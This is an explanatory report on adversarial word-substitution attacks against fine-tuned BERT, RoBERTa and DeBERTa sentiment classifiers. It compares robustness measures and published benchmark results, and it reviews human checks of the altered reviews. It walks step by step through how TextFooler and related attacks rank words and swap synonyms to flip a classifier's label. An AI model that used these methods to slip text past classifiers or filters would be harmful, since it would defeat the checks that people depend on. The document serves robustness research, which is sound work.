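# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa sentiment classifiers

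## How the classifiers are built and how robustness is measured

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Classifiers are usually tested on film reviews, because the reviewers' own scores serve as labels and nobody has to label the reviews by hand. Many classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook and the University of Washington retrained. Neither model classifies sentiment as released, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on labelled reviews. The resulting classifier often labels more than 90% of unseen reviews correctly.

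The same classifiers can fail badly on reworded texts. In a word-substitution attack, a program searches for replacement words that change the classifier's label, ideally without changing the text's meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a common attack of this kind. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its correct labels under such an attack. Whether fine-tuning weakens that ability depends on which classifiers an experimenter compares and which ratio they report.

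### Pretraining

BERT is a transformer encoder, a stack of neural-network layers that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that also reflects the text on both sides of the token. The base version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. The large version has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles, mainly with a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the original token at each of those positions. A picked token is replaced with a blank 80% of the time and a random word 10% of the time, and is left unchanged the remaining 10%. In the paper's example, when "hairy" is picked in "my dog is hairy", a blank usually replaces it, but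 the sentence occasionally becomes "my dog is apple". The procedure doesn't always use a blank because blanks never occur in the texts the model will later classify. Since any visible word might be wrong, the model also has to work out from context what belongs at every position.

BERT was also trained on a second task, predicting whether one passage followed another in the source or came from somewhere else. Every input to BERT begins with a special marker token, and the next-sentence prediction uses only that token's final vector. Fine-tuning for classification later uses the same vector.

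In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked-word prediction task but changed most of the rest of the training procedure. They dropped the next-sentence task and chose new words to mask each time a text was repeated, whereas BERT's training data had reused a fixed set of masks. They also increased the batch size from 256 sequences to about 8,000, the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes, and the vocabulary from 30,000 to 50,000 pieces. The name stands for "robustly optimized BERT approach", but "robustly" refers to the training recipe, and the paper's benchmarks don't include adversarial attacks.

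On SST-2, a sentiment dataset described below, the large RoBERTa scored 96.4% on the development set, compared with 93.2% or 93.7% for the large BERT (the paper prints both figures). More than half of that gain came without extra pretraining text. RoBERTa scored 95.3% when pretrained only on BERT's books and Wikipedia, although it had processed roughly three times as many sequences as BERT. Differences between RoBERTa and BERT under attack are therefore probably due more to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

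### Standard fine-tuning

To turn BERT into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues add one output layer, the classification head. The head multiplies the first token's final vector by a matrix with one row per label, which gives one score per label, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For two labels and the base model, the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. These start at random values, and all other parameters start at their pretrained values. Training then updates all 110 million parameters together.

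For SST-2, the paper used batches of 32 examples and three passes over the data, and any of its results can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Google TPU. The base model reached 93.5% accuracy on the SST-2 test set and the large model 94.9%. Fine-tuning the large model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so the team repeated it several times with different randomly initialized output layers and data orders, then kept the run that did best on development data. Fine-tuning the same BERT model can therefore produce different classifiers, and researchers usually choose among them only by accuracy on unaltered text.

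Instead of updating every weight, one can freeze the pretrained model and train only a new classifier on its vectors. On named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), the base model scored 96.1 on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) with this method, against 96.4 with full fine-tuning. At least for that task, the pretrained vectors already contained most of the information needed.

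### The three review datasets

The oldest of the three is Rotten Tomatoes, or MR, which Pang and Lee (2005) built for *Seeing stars*. It holds 10,662 snippets from the Rotten Tomatoes review site, half positive and half negative. A snippet is usually one sentence of about twenty words. Each takes its label from the full review's verdict, "fresh" or "rotten", so the label does not always match the snippet's own sentiment. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, cite a snippet that calls a film "empty and unsatisfying" but is labeled positive because the reviewer gave three stars out of five.

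Socher and colleagues built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) from the same snippets. They removed 57 foreign-language snippets, split the rest into 11,855 sentences and had three crowdworkers rate every phrase in each sentence on a slider. SST labels therefore reflect how readers interpreted the words, whereas MR labels reflect what the critic thought of the film. SST-2, the two-way version, omits neutral sentences, leaving 6,920 for training and 872 for development (Potts, *Supervised sentiment analysis*, Stanford lecture slides).

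Devlin and colleagues report about 67,000 training examples for SST-2, probably because their version includes phrases as well as sentences. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists "funny yet" as a positive item. Training on such fragments teaches a model about individual words directly, so classifiers trained on this version may depend on single words to a different degree than those trained only on sentences.

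MR and SST-2 share their sentences, so results on the two are not independent, and a classifier trained on one may be tested on its own training sentences in the other. The labels still make a visible difference to accuracy. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences against attacks, reports 91.54% for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 and 85.55% on MR, which keeps lukewarm snippets and has some labels that contradict the text.

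Stanford distributes IMDB as 25,000 training and 25,000 test examples, which are whole reviews averaging over 200 words. According to the notes in Hugging Face's copy of the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, negative reviews scored at most 4 out of 10 and positive ones at least 7. No film appears in both halves, so memorising titles and actors does not help. Long reviews give an attacker many more places to substitute a word. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), an earlier benchmark of defences, gives length as the reason IMDB is harder to defend than AG News, a dataset of much shorter news texts.

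### The measures and how they fit together

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. Texts it mislabeled before the attack still count as wrong. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. The robustness gap is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

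Suppose there are n texts, of which the classifier gets c right, and the attack flips f of those. Clean accuracy is c/n, the success rate is f/c, and accuracy under attack is (c − f)/n. It follows that

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

and that the robustness gap equals clean accuracy times the success rate. Published figures obey this when the definitions match. For BGE-M3, a newer text-embedding model, Wang and Lin report clean accuracy of 93.36% on SST-2 and a TextFooler success rate of 92.94%. The formula gives 6.59%, exactly the accuracy under attack that they list. They also report a "performance drop rate", one minus the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, which by the same algebra is the success rate again.

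Papers do not all define attack success rate the same way. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) divides successful attacks by initially correct predictions, as above. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) does the same, with the stated aim of keeping clean accuracy from confounding the result. *Searching for an Effective Defender* divides by all texts attempted, which gives the same rate only if the attack skips texts that were already misclassified. In *TextDecepter* (2020), the attack success rate is the robustness gap, original accuracy minus accuracy after the attack. A reader who compares success rates across papers without checking the denominator can easily be several points off.

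Even with one set of definitions, the choice of measure can decide which classifier looks more robust. Take two invented classifiers and 1,000 reviews:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 940 |
| Flipped by the attack | 450 | 480 |
| Clean accuracy | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Attack success rate | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Robustness gap | 45.0 points | 48.0 points |

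Model B gives more right answers under attack, and yet it has the higher success rate and the wider gap. Its success rate could rise to 52.1% before it lost its lead in accuracy under attack. (With 1,000 reviews, each accuracy under attack also carries a standard error of about 1.6 points, so nobody should make much of a one-point lead.)

The attack success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. This reduces the influence of clean accuracy but doesn't remove it, because two models can classify different texts correctly. Suppose model B correctly classifies the same 900 texts as model A, plus 40 borderline ones, and the attack flips the same 450 of the shared texts for both models and 30 of the extra 40 for B. B is as robust as A on every text that A classifies correctly, yet the attack's success rate is higher against B (51.1% versus 50%) because B also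 classifies some fragile texts correctly.

This happens in real data too. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned several models to detect biased text, with and without an earlier round of fine-tuning on a related dataset. For GPT-2-medium on gender bias, the extra round raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%. The attack success rate rose from 45.2% to 49.1%, which looks like a loss of robustness, but accuracy under attack also rose slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%. For BERT-large on the same task, the success rate rose by 2.8 points and accuracy under attack stayed at 38.3%. Turbal and colleagues warn that a model can improve on accuracy under attack while becoming less robust by their main measure.

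These numbers also depend on the attack and on the limits placed on it. The BGE-M3 classifier that kept 6.59% accuracy under TextFooler kept 38.00% under TextBugger, another standard attack. One of the attacks in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations* may replace up to 20 words, which is less than a tenth of a typical IMDB review but would be a whole MR snippet. Many papers therefore also report the share of words replaced or the number of queries the attack needed, because a classifier that fails only after many words are replaced is more robust than one that fails after a single synonym swap.

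### Robustness compared with what

A pretrained BERT has no sentiment head to attack, so there is no earlier classifier to compare against when claiming that fine-tuning loses robustness. Attaching a random head would give results little better than guessing. Devlin and colleagues note that the front token's vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", because it was trained on the next-sentence task. RoBERTa was pretrained without that task, so its front vector had no training target of its own.

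Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can both make a useless classifier look robust. A program that calls every review positive gets 500 out of 1,000 right on a balanced test set, and no rewording changes its output. The attack success rate against it is therefore zero and its accuracy under attack is 50%, better than either Model A or Model B. Compared with this program, almost any training that makes a model respond to words would count as a loss of robustness. Wang and Lin left generative models such as Llama 3 8B out of their benchmark for a similar reason. These models had lower clean accuracy than BERT in preliminary tests, and Wang and Lin considered it misleading to credit a weak classifier with a low attack success rate.

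Even without a classification head, we can get a sentiment prediction from the pretrained model by appending a blank to the review and checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to "great" or "terrible" there. This gives us a classifier to attack, but it is only a partial solution because its accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. It is therefore another constructed classifier rather than a neutral baseline.

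In practice, researchers compare two working classifiers, and what they can learn depends on which two they choose. The simplest comparison is between versions of the same model after shorter and longer training, such as one pass over the data and four. This can show whether additional fine-tuning reduces robustness. But clean accuracy usually changes too, so the comparison has the same problem as the one between Models A and B.

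Comparing two fine-tuning methods at equal clean accuracy avoids that problem. If full fine-tuning and a frozen model with a trained head both have 90% clean accuracy, then by the formula above, accuracy under attack, success rate and robustness gap must all rank them in the same order. The difference in accuracy under attack between such a pair is called effective robustness. These pairs are hard to find because the methods rarely reach the same clean accuracy without adjustment. The comparison tests how the way the weights change affects robustness, not whether fine-tuning itself harms it.

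The closest approach to a true before-and-after comparison is to fine-tune a published sentiment classifier further and attack both versions on the same test texts. Both versions have a working classification head, but the second round of training usually uses new data, so a change in robustness could come from the new reviews and their labels as easily as from the additional training. In a related design, Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 600 examples of the target task, either directly or after a first round on 12,000 examples from a related dataset. Where training loss differed drastically, they trained the two versions to roughly comparable levels. Both versions end with the same target task, so the design isolates the effect of the earlier round but cannot show how much fine-tuning on the final 600 examples reduces robustness.

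## Attack experiments on finished classifiers

Most evidence that sentiment classifiers are fragile comes from attacks on classifiers that have finished training. These attacks are usually black-box, meaning the attacker can submit any text and see the label and its probability, but can't see the model's weights or training data. Anyone using a classifier over the web has roughly the same access, provided the service returns probabilities and allows many queries.

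### TextFooler on one review

Jin and colleagues print a one-sentence review from MR that TextFooler altered: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word, but the attack runs the same way against BERT. (The sentence and the substitutions are real. The probabilities below are only illustrative.)

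TextFooler begins by finding out which words matter to this particular classifier. It deletes one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. Say the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.96 for the whole sentence and 0.71 once "contrived" is gone. The importance of "contrived" is then 0.25. "Totally" might score 0.11, "situations" 0.08 and "characters" 0.01. If X is the text, Y the correct label and F the classifier's probability for that label, then

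importance of word w = F(Y | X) − F(Y | X without w)

If deleting a word is enough to flip the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, that rise equals the fall in the correct label's probability, so the score doubles. The ranking stays the same, because a word whose deletion pushes the correct label's probability below 0.5 already outranks every word whose deletion does not.

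TextFooler then skips stop words such as "the", "in", "are" and "from", since replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. Eight of the twelve words remain, and the attack works through them from most to least important.

For "contrived", TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms using word vectors. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. It keeps only words whose cosine similarity to the original (how closely the two vectors point the same way) is above 0.7. A part-of-speech filter then removes candidates that aren't adjectives.

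The attack tries each remaining candidate in the sentence. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the sentences before and after the change into vectors, and the attack drops any candidate that makes the two too dissimilar. The paper's prose describes comparing the altered sentence with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the version produced by the previous substitution, which would let small shifts in meaning add up over several substitutions.

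TextFooler now queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any flip the label, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves to the next word. Here "engineered" might lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.80, "fully" (for "totally") to 0.62, and "circumstances" (for "situations") to 0.45, which changes the label to positive. In the final text, the characters are "cast in impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged from reality". "Estranged" was not replaced, either because it ranked lower or because no permitted synonym helped.

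TextFooler's search is greedy. It takes the best step available at each word and never goes back, so it can miss a combination of substitutions that would have worked. A classifier's accuracy under TextFooler is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against a perfect search under the same rules.

The ranking step accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on MR by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random, accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. That is still about 18 points below clean accuracy, so substitutions at arbitrary positions also cause errors. The sentence-similarity filter has a smaller effect on accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, but made the substitutions stranger. In one review, the attack changed "expressive" faces to "affective" faces with the filter and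 "diction" faces without it.

### How other attacks differ

TextBugger can replace words or misspell them by inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting letters. When looking for synonyms, it considers 5 neighbours per word by default, compared with 50 for TextFooler (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023, *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*). It also has no part-of-speech check.

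PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-compiled dictionary database. It ranks words for replacement by combining each word's importance with how much its best synonym lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label.

The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts instead of improving a single one. In each round it favours the texts closest to flipping the label, mixes their substitutions and adds new ones. This explores more combinations than a greedy search, but it usually needs more queries.

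BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose replacement words, since BERT was pretrained to predict missing words. The candidates fit the surrounding sentence, which synonym tables can't guarantee, but they may not mean the same as the words they replace.

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with a genetic attack and TextBugger on an LSTM trained on IMDB. TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words. The genetic attack succeeded 97.0% of the time but changed 14.7% of the words, and TextBugger succeeded 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9%. Later studies probably chose TextFooler so often because it had a high success rate and changed few words.

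### The 2019 results

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of BERT on three sets of reviews and trained two older networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), on the same data. The third set, Yelp, contains business reviews. They ran the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each set and did not limit how many words it could change. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

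| | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 78.0% → 2.8% | 89.2% → 0.0% | 93.8% → 1.1% |
| LSTM | 80.7% → 3.1% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 96.0% → 2.1% |
| BERT | 86.0% → 11.5% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 97.0% → 6.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, accuracy fell below 10% for almost all models and tasks, but for BERT on the review datasets this is true only of Yelp. The paper's text gives the Yelp drop as 95.6% to 6.8%, which differs slightly from its table. Against BERT, the attack replaced 16.7% of the words in an MR snippet and 6.1% of those in an IMDB review, or about thirteen words in a review of average length. It needed 166 queries per MR text and 1,134 per IMDB text.

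BERT had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets, the highest accuracy under attack and the smallest robustness gap. On IMDB its gap was 77.3 points, compared with 89.5 for the LSTM. The attack also had to change more words to fool BERT. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are in general harder to attack, the opposite of a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the three models differ in architecture, and only BERT had its whole network pretrained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of pretraining.

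A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that TextFooler mostly exploits weaknesses specific to the classifier it targets, rather than making reviews much harder to classify in general. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one model and gave them to the others. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM and 90.2% of those that had fooled the CNN. The LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of those that had fooled BERT.

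### A benchmark on the whole test set

These numbers are seven years old and come from only 1,000 texts. In January 2025 Wang and Lin published results for newer models on all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. They fine-tuned each model for four passes over the data and chose the learning rate by validation accuracy. They then ran attacks from TextAttack, a widely used software library, with its default settings. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, the benchmark covers DeBERTa, a later Microsoft model of the same general type. The rows below are for models without a defence, and the gaps and success rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

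| | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.54% | 93.79% | 95.22% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler | 6.59% | 7.80% | 8.57% |
| Robustness gap, TextFooler | 84.95 points | 85.99 points | 86.65 points |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 92.8% | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Accuracy under TextBugger | 28.08% | 31.52% | 39.65% |
| Robustness gap, TextBugger | 63.46 points | 62.27 points | 55.57 points |

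Clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler rise together. DeBERTa classified 67 more sentences correctly than BERT before the attack and 36 more after it. Because its lead shrank, DeBERTa's robustness gap was 1.7 points wider than BERT's. The gap alone would make DeBERTa look less robust than BERT, just as it made the invented Model B look less robust than Model A.

When an attack nearly always succeeds, higher clean accuracy almost automatically widens the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. At the attack's 92.8% success rate against BERT, each extra point of clean accuracy adds about 0.93 points to the gap. DeBERTa's clean accuracy is 3.68 points higher than BERT's, which would have widened the gap by about 3.4 points at that rate. The gap widened by half as much because the attack succeeded slightly less often against DeBERTa.

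The pattern also depends on the attack and the dataset. Under TextBugger, the gap narrows as clean accuracy rises, by almost 8 points from BERT to DeBERTa. On MR, accuracy under TextFooler was 3.94% for BERT, 6.75% for RoBERTa and 9.94% for DeBERTa, and DeBERTa had the smallest gap. In all of these comparisons, the model with higher clean accuracy is at least as accurate under attack as the other models.

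The differences under TextFooler are small, though. BERT still classified 120 sentences correctly and RoBERTa 142, a lead of 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if we treat the two results as independent. Wang and Lin also report only one figure per model, and a second fine-tuning run with a different randomly initialized head could change it. Still, all three classifiers fail on more than nine sentences in ten when the attacker can change any number of words. The benchmark can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models also differ in pretraining and size (DeBERTa has 184 million parameters).

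### Why RoBERTa scores 8% in one study and 40% in another

Raman and colleagues also attacked a fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy from 93.6% to 40.2%. The clean accuracy was almost the same as in Wang and Lin's benchmark, but accuracy under attack differed by 32 points, even though the two experiments were nominally identical. That difference is far larger than any between BERT and RoBERTa within either study.

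Most of the difference probably comes from the cap on how many words the attack may change. Raman and colleagues set it at 10% for SST-2, whereas the default attack has no cap. SST-2 sentences average about 17 words, so 10% allows only one or two substitutions. The 2019 attack on BERT replaced about three words in an average MR snippet. The altered review about "engineered circumstances" has three changes in twelve words, or 25%, so a study with a cap of 10% or 15% would not have counted it as a success.

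Two other studies used a 15% cap, and their results fall in between: *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) and *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022). All rows below are for SST-2.

| Study | Model | Cap on words changed | Texts attacked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
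|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin | BERT | none | 1,821 | 91.54% | 6.59% |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT | 15% | 1,000 | 93.2% | 25.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | BERT | 15% | 872 | 92.4% | 32.8% |
| Raman and colleagues | BERT | 10% | 1,000 | 91.9% | 38.3% |
| Wang and Lin | RoBERTa | none | 1,821 | 93.79% | 7.80% |
| Raman and colleagues | RoBERTa | 10% | 1,000 | 93.6% | 40.2% |

The other settings explain much less because they hardly varied. Raman and colleagues set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.84 and the synonym set at 50 words, as did Zhu and colleagues. Raman and colleagues describe both values as defaults and say that they changed no other constraint, so Wang and Lin's attack should have had the same limits. Changing these settings could matter a great deal in principle, since a longer synonym list or a lower similarity threshold gives the search more to try.

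The choice of test texts cannot account for the difference either, because the standard error is about 1.5 points for an accuracy of 40% on 1,000 texts. Changing the denominator would also make little difference. *S-GBT*, a 2026 study of certified defences, attacks only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand and reports the share still classified correctly afterwards. It calls this share accuracy under attack, but it equals one minus the attack success rate. By that definition, Wang and Lin's RoBERTa would score 8.3% instead of 7.8%, and Raman and colleagues' would score 42.9% instead of 40.2%.

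The studies also trained their models differently. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes on the larger version of SST-2, which includes phrases. Wang and Lin used only whole sentences and made four passes. Raman and colleagues allowed up to twenty passes and averaged over three runs. Such differences may explain why the two studies with a 15% cap disagree by 7.5 points on nominally the same model. That gap gives a rough idea of how much two careful experiments can differ for reasons other than the cap.

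The cap explains less of the difference between results on IMDB. BERT's accuracy under attack was 30.7% with a 10% cap in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but only 0.8% with a 15% cap in Zhang and colleagues', well below the 13.6% that Jin and colleagues found with no cap. A 15% cap allows 30 substitutions in a 200-word review, more than twice what TextFooler needed on average in 2019, so it would seldom limit the attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked only 200 IMDB reviews, but sampling error on 200 texts is two or three points, too little to explain the gap of about 13 points between their result and Jin and colleagues'. The classifiers were trained separately and the attacks used separate software, and either difference could be responsible. Zhang and colleagues also describe their cap inconsistently, as a maximum in the text and as an average in a table caption.

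The names of the other attacks also don't reliably indicate what an experimenter ran. Under "TextBugger", RoBERTa kept 65.4% accuracy in Raman and colleagues' study and 31.52% in Wang and Lin's. Raman and colleagues capped the number of changes and allowed only word substitutions, not misspellings. They limited BERT-Attack to 100 queries per text, and BERT kept 68.7% accuracy on SST-2. Zhang and colleagues found 20.7% with an attack that averaged 96 queries and so must often have used more than 100. BERT-Attack did more damage than TextFooler in their experiment but far less in Raman and colleagues'.

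RoBERTa's scores of 8% and 40% reflect different limits on the attacker, and neither is its true robustness. For the 8% score, the attack could make any number of substitutions that passed the filters, even if a quarter of the words in a sentence were new. Human readers have to judge whether such sentences still express the same opinion. For the 40% score, the attack could replace only one or two words in a typical sentence, and even then RoBERTa lost more than half of its correct answers. RoBERTa did slightly better than BERT under both sets of rules, so comparisons within a study seem more reliable than the scores themselves.

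### A 2025 study with an untrained-looking BERT

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, RANLP 2025) reports a much larger difference between the two models. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 48% to 3%, while BERT-Attack had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa.

The BERT result is hard to use because the model classified only 48 of 100 examples correctly before the attack. Guessing gets about 50% on SST-2, and a fine-tuned BERT gets over 90%. One would expect an accuracy of 48% from a classification head that still has its random starting weights. The paper names the general-purpose "BERT-base-uncased" as its model, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Because the model did no better than chance, flipping 45 of its 48 correct predictions reveals little about a working sentiment classifier.

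The RoBERTa result comes from a different attack and only 20 texts. The methods section lists RoBERTa under question answering, not sentiment. RoBERTa got 7 of the 20 texts right before the attack, so the attack's 0% success rate is based on seven attempts. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail seven times in a row about one time in twelve. One table also gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 35%, while the summary table gives 20%. The study therefore can't support the claim that RoBERTa is much more robust than BERT, and the two larger experiments above found a difference of only one or two points under TextFooler.

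### Results from 2026

BERT was still a target in 2026, mostly as a standard test for new attacks. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) built a new genetic attack, GAversary, and tested it on TextAttack's ready-made BERT classifier for MR. They compared it with BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT to propose replacements, and with A2T, which needs few queries because it uses the model's gradients to decide which words to change.

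| | Accuracy on MR | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.24% | | |
| A2T | 59.76% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.49% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.51% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary did the most damage, but it also changed the most words and had no limit on sentence similarity or part of speech. Even so, it left BERT with higher accuracy than TextFooler did in 2019, when BERT fell to 11.5% with 16.7% of words changed. GAversary's search method is a more likely explanation than any improvement in BERT. It picks the words to replace at random and then selects among the altered texts, and Jin and colleagues had already found that an attack is far weaker without ranking words by importance. The older networks were again less accurate than BERT under attack, at 5.82% for a CNN and 7.04% for an LSTM.

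Singh and colleagues give examples that show how the attacks differ. In a review praising "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking", BAE replaced "powerful" with "short", which is grammatical but no longer praise. A2T and GAversary both replaced it with "emphatic", which is closer in meaning but ungrammatical after "a". All three attacks count as successes if the only test is whether the classifier's label flipped. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found in one group of its tests that TextFooler's lead over another attack reversed when the comparison included only altered texts whose correct label had not changed.

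*SEP-Attack* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% against BERT on IMDB with a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops the altered text on a substitute model before submitting it to the real target. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, BERT correctly classified about nine in ten of the reviews that had fooled another model. TextFooler stops changing a text as soon as its own target misclassifies it, so it does not search for changes that would also fool other models. An attack designed for transfer can evidently do much better, at least on long reviews. Against BERT, SEP-Attack's advantage over the next best method was 53.7% on IMDB and 18.3% on the short texts of AG News. If the result holds up under tight limits on the number of changes, hiding a classifier's probabilities or restricting queries would offer little protection.

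The nearest evidence for ModernBERT, a late-2024 redesign of BERT, comes from a different task. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained the model to detect machine-written text, with altered examples in the training data. After synonym replacement, it ranked a machine-written text above a human one about 96% of the time. After paraphrasing, it caught only about half of the machine-written texts at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms. Paraphrasing is likely to change the style that this detection depends on, but a good paraphrase preserves a review's sentiment. These figures therefore can't replace a test of ModernBERT on reviews, and the DeBERTa and BGE-M3 rows in Wang and Lin's benchmark are a better guide to how newer encoders behave on that task.

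## Human checks of the altered texts

An attack exposes a classifier error only if the altered text still deserves its original label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a film review in which TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT switched its label from positive to negative, and many people would do the same. The attack still counts as a success and lowers BERT's measured robustness. If most successful attacks were like this one, the robustness gap would mainly reflect damage to the reviews rather than classifier errors.

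Several teams have tested this objection by showing altered texts to people, and their conclusions range from "mostly fine" to "almost all invalid". They disagree largely because some asked whether a review was positive or negative, while others asked whether the changes preserved its meaning. A clumsy substitution can change a sentence's meaning without turning praise into criticism, and whether the classifier made a mistake depends only on the sentiment label.

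### Do readers still give the same label?

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 MR snippets that TextFooler had altered. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. They rated the grammar of the altered snippets 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. The altered snippets scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals, where "similar" counts as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The check was small and used snippets altered to fool the LSTM. TextFooler has to change slightly more words to fool BERT, so the texts it alters for BERT may be a little worse.

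Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, attacked a fine-tuned RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews. They recruited 120 people to rate the sentiment of the altered reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with three or four ratings per text on average. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the reviews, and 93% of those successes kept their sentiment, meaning that the average rating fell on the correct side of 3. The analysis left out 80 texts that averaged exactly 3, which probably makes the attacks look somewhat better than they were. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still gave the review 1.0, presumably because the rest of it was negative enough.

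Mozes and colleagues also had 43 crowdworkers attack the same reviews by hand. The workers replaced single words, saw RoBERTa's response after each change and had instructions to preserve meaning and grammar. They fooled RoBERTa on 48.8% of the reviews, but only 58% of those altered texts kept their sentiment, so about 28% of the reviews yielded a valid adversarial example. The workers therefore produced valid examples less often than TextFooler, but each took them 11 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler (not counting the queries used to highlight important words for the workers).

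The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 adults about reviews of up to 50 words from Rotten Tomatoes, IMDB and Yelp. Nine attacks had altered some of the reviews to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant labelled a mix of five altered and five unaltered reviews, and did not see two versions of the same review in that part of the survey.

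Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The paper concludes that people would put 28% of altered texts in a different class, but participants also did this with 11% of the unaltered ones. The results also varied greatly between attacks.

| Attack | Correct label, short reviews (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Sentiment kept, IMDB (Mozes and colleagues) |
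|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 84.2% | 86% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% |

Readers identified the sentiment of reviews altered by TextFooler about as well as that of unaltered reviews, with no statistically significant difference. With reviews altered by BAE, they did little better than guessing. BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and these can reverse the sentiment, since "terrible" fits most sentences that contain "wonderful". Much of BERT's loss of accuracy under BAE in Singh and colleagues' experiment on MR was therefore probably due to reviews that no longer expressed their original sentiment. Readers did much better with BAE's altered IMDB reviews, because a long review can lose a few telling words and still have a clear verdict.

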